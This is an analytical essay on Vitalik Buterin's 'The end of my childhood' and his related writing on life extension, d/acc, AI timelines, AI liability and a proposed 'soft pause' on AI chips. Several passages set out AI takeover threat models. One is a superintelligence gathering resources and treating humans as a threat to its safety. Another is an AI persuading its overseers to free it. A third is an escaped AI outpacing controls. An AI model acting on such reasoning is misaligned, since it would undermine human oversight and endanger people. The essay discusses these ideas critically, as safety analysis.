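# Vitalik Buterin's "The end of my childhood" and his views on longevity, AI timelines and defensive acceleration

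## Buterin's view of technology before the essay

*The end of my childhood* is a personal essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, about growing older, his changed role in the world and life extension, which is medical research to slow or end biological ageing so that people can live far longer. The news site U.Today noted that he published it on his thirtieth birthday, 31 January 2024. The essay gives no date for the arrival of advanced AI and never mentions d/acc, his programme of speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power. To learn what he thought about AI and d/acc at thirty, readers need a longer essay, *My techno-optimism*, which he published on 27 November 2023.

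Buterin comes from Russia and grew up in Canada, where he spent much of high school on mathematics competitions. In 2013 he worked for a summer in Spain with his boss at *Bitcoin Magazine*, then extended his leave from university to a year. Bitcoin is a currency that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together with no bank in charge. In January 2014 Buterin presented Ethereum, a blockchain that can also run programs, at a conference in Miami. Several hundred people cheered, which persuaded him not to return to university. In *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, Fortune's cryptocurrency editor, Roberts (2023), ranked Ethereum second among blockchains by value and wrote that Buterin's influence had spread well beyond cryptocurrency.

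Two of Buterin's ventures outside finance are relevant to the essay. He helped set up Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro, in the spring of 2023, and there he watched people ten years younger than him lead projects in cryptography and synthetic biology. The other venture is Balvi, a fund for defence against airborne disease. During the cryptocurrency bubble of 2021, Buterin received a gift of Shiba Inu coins, a joke currency. He gave a large part of them to CryptoRelief, an Indian relief group, expecting it to raise perhaps $25 million before the price collapsed. The group raised about $470 million, he told Rob Wiblin in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. CryptoRelief spent more than half on India's COVID response and medical infrastructure, and another part went to Balvi, which funds air filtering, early detection of epidemics, vaccines and research on long COVID. Balvi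 requires the projects it funds to be open source so that anyone can copy the results.

### The case against delay

Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* in response to an October 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology and markets to advance with far less hesitation. He began with three versions of a cartoon of a boy on a road. In the accelerationist's version, a bear chases the boy towards a bright castle, so only speed matters. In the version for people who distrust technology, the castle is behind the boy and a storm is ahead. In Buterin's own version, the bear is behind the boy and the road ahead forks towards the castle and the storm, so the boy would die if he stood still or took the wrong branch.

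Buterin takes the danger of delaying technology seriously. He points out that both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are visible on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, but only as dips in a rising line. Food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure saved more lives than the century's worst calamities destroyed. Delaying such progress by a decade therefore leads to a great many deaths, and Buterin complains that drug regulators and bioethicists count the deaths from failed experiments but overlook the far larger number from delayed treatments.

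Buterin then looks ahead to ending ageing and disease. He grants that this seems utopian today, but says a chip in every household object would have seemed so too in 1945. If biotechnology advances over the next 75 years as computing did over the last 75, he argues, the result may surpass almost anyone's expectations. His argument depends mostly on that condition. Much of the rise on his chart came from fewer people dying early of infection and hunger, and the people who survived still aged. The chart is good evidence that delay is harmful, but on whether biotechnology can end ageing, he offers an analogy to computing and no evidence.

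Buterin writes that version N of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that version N+1 fixes, but only because people set out to fix it. The ozone layer began to recover after governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades in which concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and states to fund the research. This is his main disagreement with Andreessen, who trusted markets. Buterin thinks the formula "maximize profit" will not lead technology in the right direction.

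### Why he treats AI as an exception

Buterin regards AI as a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one. He therefore puts it in a much smaller class than most inventions, alongside humans surpassing monkeys and multicellular life surpassing single cells. People who are unworried about AI tend to compare it to the printing press, the telephone and the aeroplane, which frightened many people and turned out well, but that record proves little about an event of the kind Buterin describes.

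Extinction is the first of Buterin's three reasons to fear AI. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Gathering resources and securing its own safety would probably help it achieve any final goal. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are a predictable threat to the machine's safety. Nobody knows how to give it the goal of protecting people in a way that would still work in unexpected situations. Buterin calls this argument speculative but says it has withstood more than a decade of scrutiny. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. In 2023, he put the chance of an outcome as terrible as extinction at around 10 percent.

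Buterin also asks whether people would like a future with superintelligent AI if they survived to see it. He asked for any depiction of such a future that one would want to live in, and the most common answer was the Culture, the interstellar civilisation in Iain Banks's novels. Its people enjoy comfort and good health, and could live for ever, though most choose to die after around 400 years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run everything. Humans who seem to do important things in the plots are usually acting for a Mind, and Buterin concludes that the humans are pets. He does not think that humans could keep the machines under orders, as in *Star Trek*. He thinks that a person who was the legal slave of an eight-year-old child could, with enough time to talk, persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. He also argues that where civilisations compete, those that leave decisions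 to the machines would outperform those that insist on human control.

Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, found this plausible but too broad. Humans still hold the world championship in chess, a fiercely competitive game, even though computers play it far better. The example is only partly reassuring, because the championship's organizers decide who may enter, and no one has that power over a war or a world market. Wiblin objected instead that he had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he did not understand kept him safe, and could imagine enjoying something like it again. Buterin conceded that people differ on this, but pointed to all those who make tens of millions and keep working. Wiblin observed that such people are a driven minority, though even a minority would be enough to keep the question open.

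The remaining fear is permanent dictatorship, which has the most to do with the politics of d/acc. According to a Chinese proverb, the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even despots had to rely on local agents and could not watch everyone, so their opponents always had somewhere to regroup. Modern transport removed the protection of distance, and AI may let a regime watch everyone. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees; a political elite of 500 might control a country by similar means. He told Wiblin that the Russian authorities already let a protest take place, identify the participants from camera footage, and knock on their doors weeks later. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire, but robots would not, so a regime with a robot army and total surveillance might never fall.

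### d/acc and its four domains

The usual remedy for the first of these fears makes the last one worse, because many people would stop a rogue AI by giving one powerful body control of AI. Buterin saw "far too many plans to save the world" like this. He had also just watched OpenAI's board of five dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, for reasons it kept secret, and then give way to the company's employees. d/acc is his attempt to reduce danger without putting one body in charge. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

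Buterin's argument starts from the offence–defence balance, which is how easy a technology makes attack compared with defence. Where defence is easy, fewer people die in conflicts. Small communities can also keep their own rules without a strong protector, which Buterin thinks is why free government does well in such places. One of his examples is Switzerland, where mountains have helped preserve a system that gives great power to the cantons and decides major questions by referendum. Another is Zomia, the highland region of Southeast Asia whose stateless peoples James C. Scott described. Buterin contrasts these with the Eurasian steppe, which is flat and open to attack on horseback. He hopes technology can make other places easier to defend, as mountains did for Switzerland.

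A few hand-picked regions cannot establish a law of history, and Buterin admits elsewhere in the essay that remoteness from central power can leave people at the mercy of local bullies. Defensive technology can also serve local rulers, as castles did in feudal Europe. When he restated the idea in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he called for defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, and explicitly not like that of the feudal lords. Buterin includes "decentralized" in d/acc because it matters who controls the defence as well as how strong it is.

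Buterin also had a practical reason for preferring defensive tools to judging wrongdoers. At his suggestion, Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects in the Ethereum community according to how many people donate, once let donors pay to reduce a project's funding. Lots of people hated it. He concluded that groups are bad at deciding together whom to punish, and that they need to make fewer such decisions when tools make harm harder to do. His example was that the faster a society can make vaccines, the less it needs to pursue people for spreading disease.

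Buterin divides defensive technology into four domains. One is large-scale physical defence, which includes armour, missile shields and resilient infrastructure. He thinks resilient infrastructure is the more underrated part, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion.

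Biological defence is the domain Buterin knows from Balvi, and a typical measure is cleaning indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light. In the interview he imagined an engineered plague in which each infected person infects 18 others. Clean air everywhere might cut that to nine or fewer without anyone changing their behaviour. Spread at a rate of nine would still cause an explosive epidemic, so his plan also needs vaccines that a village could make itself and early detection through waste water.

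In the digital world, Buterin calls protection cyber defence if reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, as with a thief who breaks into a wallet. A typical tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. A citizen could use one to prove that she holds a valid passport from her country, and vote once, without revealing her identity. Residents of Zuzalu used Zupass, an application of this kind, to prove their membership and vote anonymously.

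Information defence is for cases where people disagree about who is in the wrong, as they do over misinformation. Buterin's favourite tool of this kind is Community Notes, the system on Twitter in which users write corrections and an algorithm displays those approved by people with opposing political views, without any official deciding what is true. He admits that "defence" is a stretch for some of these tools, which mostly help well-meaning people agree.

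Buterin calls d/acc a more selective subspecies of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the movement that wants technological progress in general to go faster. He shares the movement's impatience with drug regulators, but he disagrees with it about AI and is uneasy about its enthusiasm for weapons. He writes that one can cheer American weapons in Ukraine, but that cheering military technology in general means betting that the strongest power will be in the right in most future conflicts.

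The idea of choosing which technologies come first is older than either movement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 as differential technological development, and Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it back to the Mohists of ancient China, who taught threatened cities defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. Buterin refers his readers to an Oxford paper, *Differential technology development*, in which Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) define the principle as influencing the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks of others. They use low-emission energy as their model and write mainly for funders and regulators. Buterin adopts the principle, adds a stronger commitment to democracy and dispersed power, and addresses the people who build technology, because he thought many people in AI safety told them only "you should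 just stop".

Nielsen admired the essay overall, especially for managing tensions that other visions deny, but he doubted that anyone could sort technologies neatly into defensive and offensive. States with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and a group can kill by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Buterin had already argued that a principle can hold even if its boundaries are unclear, as "freedom" does. That seems right for air filters but helps less with AI, where nearly everything has both defensive and offensive uses. Nielsen's question about money is harder to set aside. Safety is a public good, and markets supply too little of those. The makers of the COVID vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin does not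 say how the market should change.

### From tools to a merger with machines

After discussing the four domains, Buterin admits that he has not yet dealt with superintelligence. He rejects two common proposals, one of which is to let a single international body build it. In nine small Twitter polls he ran, with various candidates for the monopoly, most respondents preferred to delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone. Nielsen remarked that people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency would naturally say so, and the polls are weak evidence.

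The other proposal is what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many AIs controlled by many different parties keep one another in check. He has tried to keep power dispersed within Ethereum and knows how much effort it takes. Superintelligence would make it harder still, he told Wiblin, because a small lead can become total. If two AIs start with capabilities A and B and both grow exponentially at the same rate *r*, the ratio between them is A*e*^(*rt*) / B*e*^(*rt*) = A/B at every time *t*, so a lead of 10 percent stays at 10 percent. If the stronger AI also improves itself at a faster rate, the ratio grows. Buterin adds that even a stable balance would leave humans as pets.

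Buterin himself suggests that people should become part of the superintelligence. The first step is tools such as an AI version of Photoshop, in which the artist and the AI take turns revising a picture instead of the AI producing it from a single command. The next is brain–computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine and could shorten each exchange between them from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually the uploading of minds to computers. He notes that keeping backups could then protect people from harm, which would also be a radical form of life extension. He expects that people who take part in every step will have less reason to leave large decisions to an AI, and that developers will have something profitable to build along the way.

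Wiblin doubted that the human part of a human-AI hybrid would be useful, and asked whether an aeroplane built around a bird would cross the Atlantic faster than an ordinary aeroplane. He thought the competition that forces people to adopt AI would also force them to drop the human part, and that the interfaces would probably come too late. Buterin discussed this second objection, from short timelines, at length the following year. He replied to the analogy that flight is easy to specify and intelligence is not, that humans evolved for intricate social life, and that today's AIs already have much that is human in them because they learn from huge quantities of human text and video. This explains why human minds are valuable at the start, but not why they would stay valuable, and Buterin acknowledged that competition might eventually select even against consciousness. Nielsen was pessimistic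 for a different reason. He argued that technology moves control to those who make the tools, and that open source changes little because hardly anyone can in practice rewrite their own browser. A person whose mind depends on such tools would depend on their makers far more deeply.

### The objection that there may be only one try

Some readers focused on the remark that version N of technology causes a problem and version N+1 fixes it. People had years to notice the harm from smog, acid rain and the thinning ozone layer and respond to it. But if the first superintelligence turns against humanity and wins, nobody will be left to build the next version.

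Buterin partly answers this objection by treating AI as an exception. He applies the formula to environmental damage before he discusses AI, and he sets AI apart for nearly the same reason the objectors give: after a nuclear war or a pandemic, islands of civilisation would remain to rebuild, while a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. He therefore does not count on repairing the damage afterwards, but he has no defence that would work the first time either. Air filters and Community Notes protect against plagues and falsehoods. He says that no combination of humans with hand-held tools could withstand an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people. The merger would help if it came first, but he offers no way to ensure that, beyond wondering whether an outright ban on the most advanced AI research might prove more popular than licensing.

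Buterin could reply that if extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains, an escaped AI would be only somewhat stronger than the ones people still control, and people with most of the computers and weapons could use version N to beat it. But this argument is hard for him to make, because he rejected polytheistic AI on the ground that the strongest system may pull ahead very quickly.

Nielsen's largest worry, which he added a day after his first notes, is that there may be what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make if people knew how. This danger does not depend on superintelligence. Societies have usually responded more strongly to worse threats, and he sees d/acc as a way to reinforce that tendency. But ignorance would be the only protection against recipes for ruin, and d/acc, which he calls "a good start", has no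 account of how to preserve it. The problem is most serious in Buterin's favourite domain, because a laboratory that learns to produce a vaccine within weeks of an outbreak will also learn a lot about pathogens.

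## What the January 2024 essay argues

*The end of my childhood* has an opening and seven numbered parts, of which only the first deals with life extension. Buterin opens by describing a house in Seoul where about thirty programmers had gathered in August 2022. He could not remember ever being the oldest person in a room by such a margin. When he was their age, people had praised him as one of the wunderkinds, like Mark Zuckerberg, who were transforming the world. Now younger people were going further than he had, and he concluded that the next generation should take up his old role.

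The press noticed this passage most. *Vitalik Buterin reflects on his role* (2024), from the cryptocurrency news site The Block, treated the essay as a handover to younger people and mentioned longevity research in half a sentence. U.Today focused on Buterin's question of whether cryptocurrency had lost its original purpose.

### Three replies about death and meaning

Buterin supports life extension that would let people live for thousands or even millions of years. People often ask him whether life gets its meaning from being finite, since someone with only a little of it has to enjoy it. For years he dismissed the question. He accepted that people value scarce things more, but found it absurd that the boredom of a very long life could be worse than no longer existing. This reply is too quick, because some people sincerely judge their lives to be worse than nothing, and the dispute is about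 whether endless boredom would bring everyone to that point.

Buterin also argues that if eternal life proved dull, people could make it shorter and more exciting by fighting more wars. Nobody except a sociopath wants that, he says, and he takes this as a strong sign that people would also reject death from ageing once they had a practical way to do so. But people object to war for other reasons, such as its violence and injustice. A fairer test would be a painless drug in the water supply that took ten years off everyone's life. Most people would presumably refuse that too, and anyone who thinks a shorter life is more meaningful would have to explain why the present length happens to be about right. The argument therefore works without war, but it shows only that people do not want fewer years, and they might still not want a life with no end.

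As he grew older, Buterin decided that he needed neither argument, because everything beautiful in life is finite anyway. Friendships fade, a personality can change completely in ten years, and a city can become a different place. Someone may build an identity around debates over tax rates and public health care, then find a decade later that everyone is arguing about "wokeness" and "e/acc" instead. Such endings would continue even if people lived for two centuries, a millennium or as long as a star. He adds that people who want more of them can become digital nomads, as he did, and work while moving from country to country.

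### Williams, Fischer and the problem of boredom

The British philosopher Bernard Williams made the classic case against living forever in his essay "The Makropulos Case". John Martin Fischer of the University of California, Riverside, gave the best-known answer. Buterin cites neither, but his replies are relevant to their dispute.

Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, is the daughter of a sixteenth-century court physician who tested an elixir of life on her. About three hundred years later, her body has not aged and everything bores her. She refuses to drink the elixir again and dies.

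Williams thought that anyone would end up like her. Pereira and Timmerman (2020) set out his argument in *The (un)desirability of immortality*. People have conditional desires, such as the desire for oxygen, only on the assumption that they will go on living. Categorical desires, such as the desire to see one's children grow up, give them a reason to go on living. Given enough time, people either satisfy each categorical desire or lose interest in it. If their character stays the same, they have nothing left to live for and become unbearably bored. If they acquire completely new desires, they escape the boredom, but only by becoming someone whose life their present selves have no reason to want.

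Pereira and Timmerman retell a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan that makes this last step more plausible. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A cure would give her about sixty happy years, but she would come to hate the sports she likes and lose touch with her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

The case is awkward for Buterin, who lists a complete change of personality among the endings that should reassure people. But his observation also helps him, because if people already change completely in ten years and are glad to have lived on, such change cannot be a good reason to prefer death. Pereira and Timmerman, following the philosopher David Benatar, make a similar point about children. As a boy, one of the two wanted to be a professional footballer and didn't know what a philosopher did, but he still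 had good reason to grow up.

Fischer (2016), in *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, the Polish translation of his 1994 article "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad", argues that a person with a settled character need not run out of reasons to live. People do lose the desire for some pleasures once they have had them. A man afraid of heights may climb Mount Whitney to prove that he can, feel deeply satisfied, and never want to climb it again. Other pleasures are repeatable if people space them out. Fischer describes a traveller named André who found a perfect dish of goose liver in a small Swiss town, stayed three more days and ordered it every evening. Fischer's own example is Bach's second partita for solo violin. He also thinks Williams sets an unfair standard. People find ordinary lives worth living despite long stretches of boredom and pain, so an endless life need not be fascinating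 at every moment either.

Another philosopher, Shelly Kagan, doubts that variety would help forever. He thinks that after billions of incredible works of art, there would still be some that a person had not seen, but none that could engage them in a new way. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) reply that Kagan treats art as a supply of information that a viewer can use up. They think it would be bizarre to talk about friendship that way, as if someone who had had many friends had now got everything there was to get out of them. They also point to projects that never run out. New diseases appear while researchers are still curing the old ones, and someone who read every interesting novel on a list would find that writers had produced many more in the meantime.

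Buterin's third reply is the most useful here. People would run out of things to do only if the world stopped changing, and he is right that it does not. A very long life would probably need both the repeatable pleasures Fischer relies on and the passing things Buterin relies on. None of this proves that everyone would stay interested. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's claim, in which some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That is a serious objection to an irrevocable choice, but life extension would more likely be a series of treatments, which a person could accept for one century and decline for the next.

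### Shape and urgency

In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler raises a different objection, that a life without an end would lose its stages, risks and urgency. He compares such a life to a circle without a circumference. Buterin's third reply does not answer this objection. It shows that a long life would still contain endings, but a person could go through endings for ever without their life having a middle or a last stage. Being forty has the significance it does partly because most people die a few decades later, and the end of a friendship gives no similar sense of how far through life someone is.

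Oskam and Buben (2026), in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, reply to Scheffler that nobody experiences life as a set of stages. They draw on the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who held that people change continuously and divide the change into stages only when they stop to think about it. Nor does anyone experience their own life as complete, since they are not there once it is over. This is a good answer to the idea that death completes a life for the person who lives it. It is less convincing about planning, because people do look ahead in stages, for instance when they save for retirement. Oskam and Buben point out that expectations about such stages already vary between cultures and historical periods, so immortals could presumably develop their own.

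Buterin's argument about urgency is stronger. Oskam and Buben note that some projects have deadlines even for an immortal, who could not become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once hot-dog contests had died out. Missing such a chance might even hurt an immortal more, because the regret could last for ever. Buterin's examples also have deadlines. If a friendship is going to fade within ten years, the friends need to make the most of it now, however long they live. But many worthwhile things have no deadline, and an immortal who wanted to learn the piano could put it off indefinitely.

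Scheffler has in mind people who cannot die at all, whereas Buterin wants medicine to end ageing. Pereira and Timmerman call this medical immortality, in which illness no longer kills people but accidents and murderers still can. Suppose a woman who never ages has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. Her chance of surviving *n* years is 0.999^*n*, or about 37 percent for 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 years. Her life will end eventually, so she has some reason to start learning the piano. But because the risk is the same every year, at 900 she can still expect to live another thousand years on average, just as she could at 30. Her life would have no predictable midpoint, and the danger in any one year would be too small to hurry her much.

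Fischer admits that people may treasure some experiences because they know they will not last. He replies that loss and death also cause great suffering, and he sees no reason to think immortality would reduce the pleasure more than the pain. This is probably Buterin's best defence too, since a very long life might lose some of its shape and urgency and still be well worth having.

### Responsibility after Ukraine and FTX

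In the second part, Buterin turns to his own conduct. On the evening of 23 February 2022, he followed the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on Twitter from a hotel room in Denver. The next morning, the Ukrainian government's account asked for donations in cryptocurrency. He suspected hackers had taken over the account, warned people, and looked for someone who could confirm the request. An hour later he was sure it was genuine and said so publicly. Eight months later, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Someone posted a list of cryptocurrency's "main characters" and marked those who had fallen, and Buterin realised that most of the people he had looked up to in 2014 were among them.

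Buterin says that he was not good at making bold plans, though outsiders tend to assume that the founder of Ethereum must be. As a child he admired the good student who does his homework and averages 99 percent. He intended to work for Ripple, a payments company, in the summer of 2013, and went to Spain only because of trouble with an American visa. He made most of his decisions at Ethereum in response to pressure and requests from others. When someone suggested in 2017 that he meet Vladimir Putin, he more or less said "ok sure". Five years later he concluded that he had helped to legitimise a genocidal dictator.

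Buterin concluded that going along with other people's plans is not automatically safe or blameless. He had imagined that "mystical 'other people'" were running things, and now saw that he was one of them. The meeting with Putin supports this conclusion well, because Buterin chose to accept and his presence was useful to Putin. FTX supports it less well. Buterin says he will have himself to blame if cryptocurrency stagnates, or falls to opportunists, because he did nothing, but he does not say he could have prevented FTX's collapse. Later in the essay, he says he used to think avoiding greed was enough to make him a good person. He had repeatedly fought to reduce the founders' share of the first ether, Ethereum's currency. He now thinks cowardice and laziness can do as much harm as greed.

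After this, Buterin resolved to hold fewer meetings with powerful people who wanted only his name, and to start more projects like Zuzalu. He gave up the role of prodigy but intended to use his influence more deliberately, so press reports of a handover were only partly right.

### From optimal mechanisms to culture

Buterin spent much of his first five years in cryptocurrency trying to invent a system of governance that he could mathematically prove was the best. He stopped after finding results that showed this was impossible. He also noticed that real systems often succeed or fail because of factors his models left out, especially how much groups of participants coordinate, but also much of what people call "culture".

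He gives no worked example, but a simple one shows the difficulty. Suppose a fund pays each project the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. One donation of $100 brings the project (√100)² = $100. A hundred people who give $1 each bring it (100 × √1)² = $10,000, so the rule rewards broad support. But a rich donor can get the project the same $10,000 by giving a hundred friends $1 each to donate. The formula works as intended only if donors act separately, and it doesn't account for relationships between them.

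Buterin still uses mathematics, mainly to make rough first guesses and to limit the worst that participants can do. He thinks money explains less about cryptocurrency than people suppose, since many projects work hard to decentralize even though users supposedly do not care. In the fourth part, he maps four groups that depend on one another. Coin holders pay for the technology, intellectuals supply ideas, builders make applications, and ordinary users are the ones the others should serve. He calls the map an equal mix of idealism and description, and admits that each group can go wrong, as when applications exploit their users.

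He wants these groups to build more than a new kind of money. Bitcoin appeared just after the 2008 financial crisis as a revolt against banks, and he suspects that the public now cares less about that cause. He argues that money still matters a great deal in countries such as Argentina, Turkey and Zambia, and that cryptocurrency can serve people there. But he also wants a full set of decentralized technologies, as independent of Silicon Valley's as China's are. It would include encrypted email and messaging, social networks, and ways to sign in to websites without Google.

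Readers told Buterin that this plan lacked tools for making decisions together. Ethereum had used a primitive one in 2016 and 2017, when a team from Shanghai built Carbonvote, a site where holders of ether voted on contentious changes. The votes were only advisory, but they gave developers the confidence to go ahead. Voting by coins gives wealthy people more say. Buterin notes that there are now much richer ways to prove community membership than owning coins.

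### What he says about AI

Buterin mentions AI only in passing. After describing what his models left out, he remarks that AI can make "vibes" legible, meaning that people can use it to study, mathematically and philosophically, the hidden influences on how they deal with one another. He later tries this by asking Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available language model running on his laptop, what people now consider important. Its answer included trade and inequality but not banks or government control of currency, which added to his suspicion that cryptocurrency's original story was becoming outdated. This is weak evidence because he reports one answer from one model, which would depend on his wording and the model's training texts, and he had no similar answer from 2008 for comparison.

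Buterin gets the impression that many people from San Francisco think only AI matters, and that San Francisco is the only place that matters because it is the capital of AI. When they ask why he has not settled there, he answers that the world is big and many people still have serious problems with access to money.

He also describes a split in Silicon Valley between AI developers and the rationalists, a community that prizes careful reasoning. He recalls them as allies as late as 2020, when both resented *The New York Times* for exposing the identity of the blogger Scott Alexander. By 2024 they were opposing factions that disagreed about whether AI would turn out well by default. Buterin does not say which side he thinks is right.

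Buterin makes no forecast in the essay and gives no probability of disaster. He comes closest when he remarks that lessons from other people's experience will go out of date faster as the world starts to change faster, but he does not name AI as the cause. He discusses dates in later essays.

### How the essay relates to d/acc

The essay never mentions d/acc, so any link between them is an interpretation, but there is good evidence for it. The essay repeats several themes of *My techno-optimism*, published two months earlier, most clearly protection from surveillance. In a table of old and new technologies, Buterin proposes zero-knowledge proofs to replace an "all-seeing big brother" that keeps bad actors in check.

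He also still wants to spread power. He praises cryptocurrency as one of the few technology industries with developers all over the world, and he wants its tools to compete with those of large companies at every level. He again expresses his belief in deliberate choice, both in the lesson he draws from Ukraine and FTX and in the last part of the essay. There he writes that people created every community, ideology and country, and that these will keep fading even after medicine has ended ageing, so people will have to create new ones.

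The resemblance is limited because Buterin is asking what cryptocurrency is for, and he doesn't discuss the balance between attack and defence or how to survive a superintelligence. His enthusiasm for legible "vibes" also fits badly with d/acc, because an AI that could read a society's mood would be at least as useful to a secret police force as to a philosopher.

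## The objection from short AI timelines, 2024 to January 2025

Buterin gave figures for the danger and timing of AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in March 2024. He had lowered his estimate of the chance of an outcome as terrible as extinction from about 10 percent to 8 or 9, mainly because AI seemed to have advanced less in the past year than in the year before. He suggested that developers had learned to spend vastly more on training and could make such a large increase only once. Wiblin was surprised, because GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million to train and a large company could afford far more. Buterin's impression of a single year is weak evidence, and he changed his estimate only slightly.

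Buterin's estimate of when AI would reach a level such as superintelligence was extremely wide. He put some probability on five years, some on 50 and some on 500, without saying how much on each. He therefore wanted people to prepare for all of these cases. Even if AI was five years away and governments managed to delay it, they would need to know how to use the extra time, and he thought they should use it for slower projects such as better defences and brain–computer interfaces.

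Buterin was wary of delay. An AI just short of a lethal superintelligence might earn its maker trillions of dollars, so stopping everyone from building one would probably take something close to a global government. Factions would then fight to control that government, and it might also ban other things, such as genetic engineering to make people more intelligent, which he supports. For the time being, he liked the British government's approach of learning to evaluate AI models while regulating them very little. Officials could then act competently at a critical moment, though he admitted that nobody knows whether there will be a clear warning.

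### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Wiblin raised an argument from the computer scientist Wei Dai that advanced AI will speed up research in every direction, and that a single direction that favours attackers could be enough to cause extinction. Buterin replied that strong defence in one domain can make up for weak defence in another. He said that although cannons defeated castles, it is unclear whether war as a whole favours attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. This answer is reasonable for conquest but works less well for extinction, because good fortifications don't help against a plague that nobody can stop. Buterin did accept that the transition could be dangerous even if the technology eventually favoured defence.

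He was most hopeful about software. If everyone had a perfect bug-finding tool, attackers would have it too, but programmers could run it before releasing their code. Wiblin objected that nobody can rewrite a human being in the same way. Buterin proposed putting protective software between people and the world, as some cryptocurrency wallets already do when they warn of a suspicious payment. He was less confident about disease. Waste-water tests tuned to COVID would probably catch a modified COVID, but an entirely new pathogen would be much harder to detect. He was open to the possibility that some sectors would eventually have to slow down.

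### Three years, and then three more

On 5 January 2025, in *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin addressed the objection to his programme that he found most compelling. People in AI safety argued that his plan would be fine if strong AI were half a century away, but artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) looked about three years off, with superintelligence another three years after that. They said vaccines, secure software and better public debate would take too long, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous work, even if that upset powerful people.

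Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered little on this beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He wrote that superintelligence might take five years or fifty, and did not adopt the critics' timeline. But he asked what regulation he would support in the worst case, where the risk was high and superintelligence might be only five years away.

He had two reservations about regulation in general. The first was that rules tend to fit the technology of the day too closely. SB-1047, a bill proposed in California in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million, by Buterin's figure, and OpenAI's o1 shifted much of the cost from training a model to running it. The second was that governments normally exempt their own militaries, and the companies that work closely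 with them, from safety rules, though he considered militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligence.

### Liability

Buterin's first proposal is liability, which lets people sue those responsible for the harm an AI does. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI is for. Users who feared a lawsuit would prefer AI that kept responding to their instructions over systems that acted on their own. Developers would also have less reason to keep their models secret or surveil their customers.

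The standard objection to making users liable is that many could never pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replied that a developer's average customer has enough to lose to insist on safe products, but he accepted that someone richer should also be liable, such as deployers, who offer AI as a service, or developers, who build it. Neither has much control over an open-source model once other people can run and alter it. He accepted this gap, partly because he expected the most powerful models to be closed. He compared liability to a tax that people would owe only on what they chose to keep under their control.

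He also suggested making the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a laboratory's DNA-synthesis machine and used it to make a pathogen, the laboratory would be liable for its poor security. Everyone who ran computers or biological equipment would then have a reason to protect them, no matter who had built the AI. This is the best part of the proposal, and it partly answers Nielsen's question about who would pay for defence.

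Liability is much weaker against the largest dangers. Nobody can sue after extinction, and a company worth $10 billion has no more to lose from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $10 billion one. Lawsuits over smaller accidents could make developers more cautious, but if superintelligence is five years away, few such accidents may happen before then. Buterin acknowledges that liability does not solve the problem of militaries and others who are above the law.

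### The soft pause

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to impose what he calls a soft pause, cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Simpler versions would have owners register their AI hardware and let inspectors verify its location. In the version he describes in most detail, every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that needed fresh signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The chips would stop working if any of the three did not sign.

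The signatures would not name particular devices, so the three bodies could not approve one chip without approving all of them. A government could not shut down private companies while keeping its own military computers running. Buterin thought limiting everyone equally was better than a proposal from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race ahead and then force China to accept limits.

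He gave several other reasons for the design:

- Developers would lose little until there were signs that an AI close to superintelligence was becoming dangerous.
- Laptops and phones would be exempt, and the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage governments from extending the system to them.
- The quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology, so a tenfold or hundredfold cut could decide whether people defeated a runaway AI.

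The scheme would take time to work, because only newly made chips would contain the component. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and nobody scrapped old chips, those chips would still supply 12.5 percent of the total three years after every manufacturer complied. A pause could not yet cut computing power by 90 percent, Buterin's minimum. If superintelligence were five years away, governments would have to agree on the scheme almost at once.

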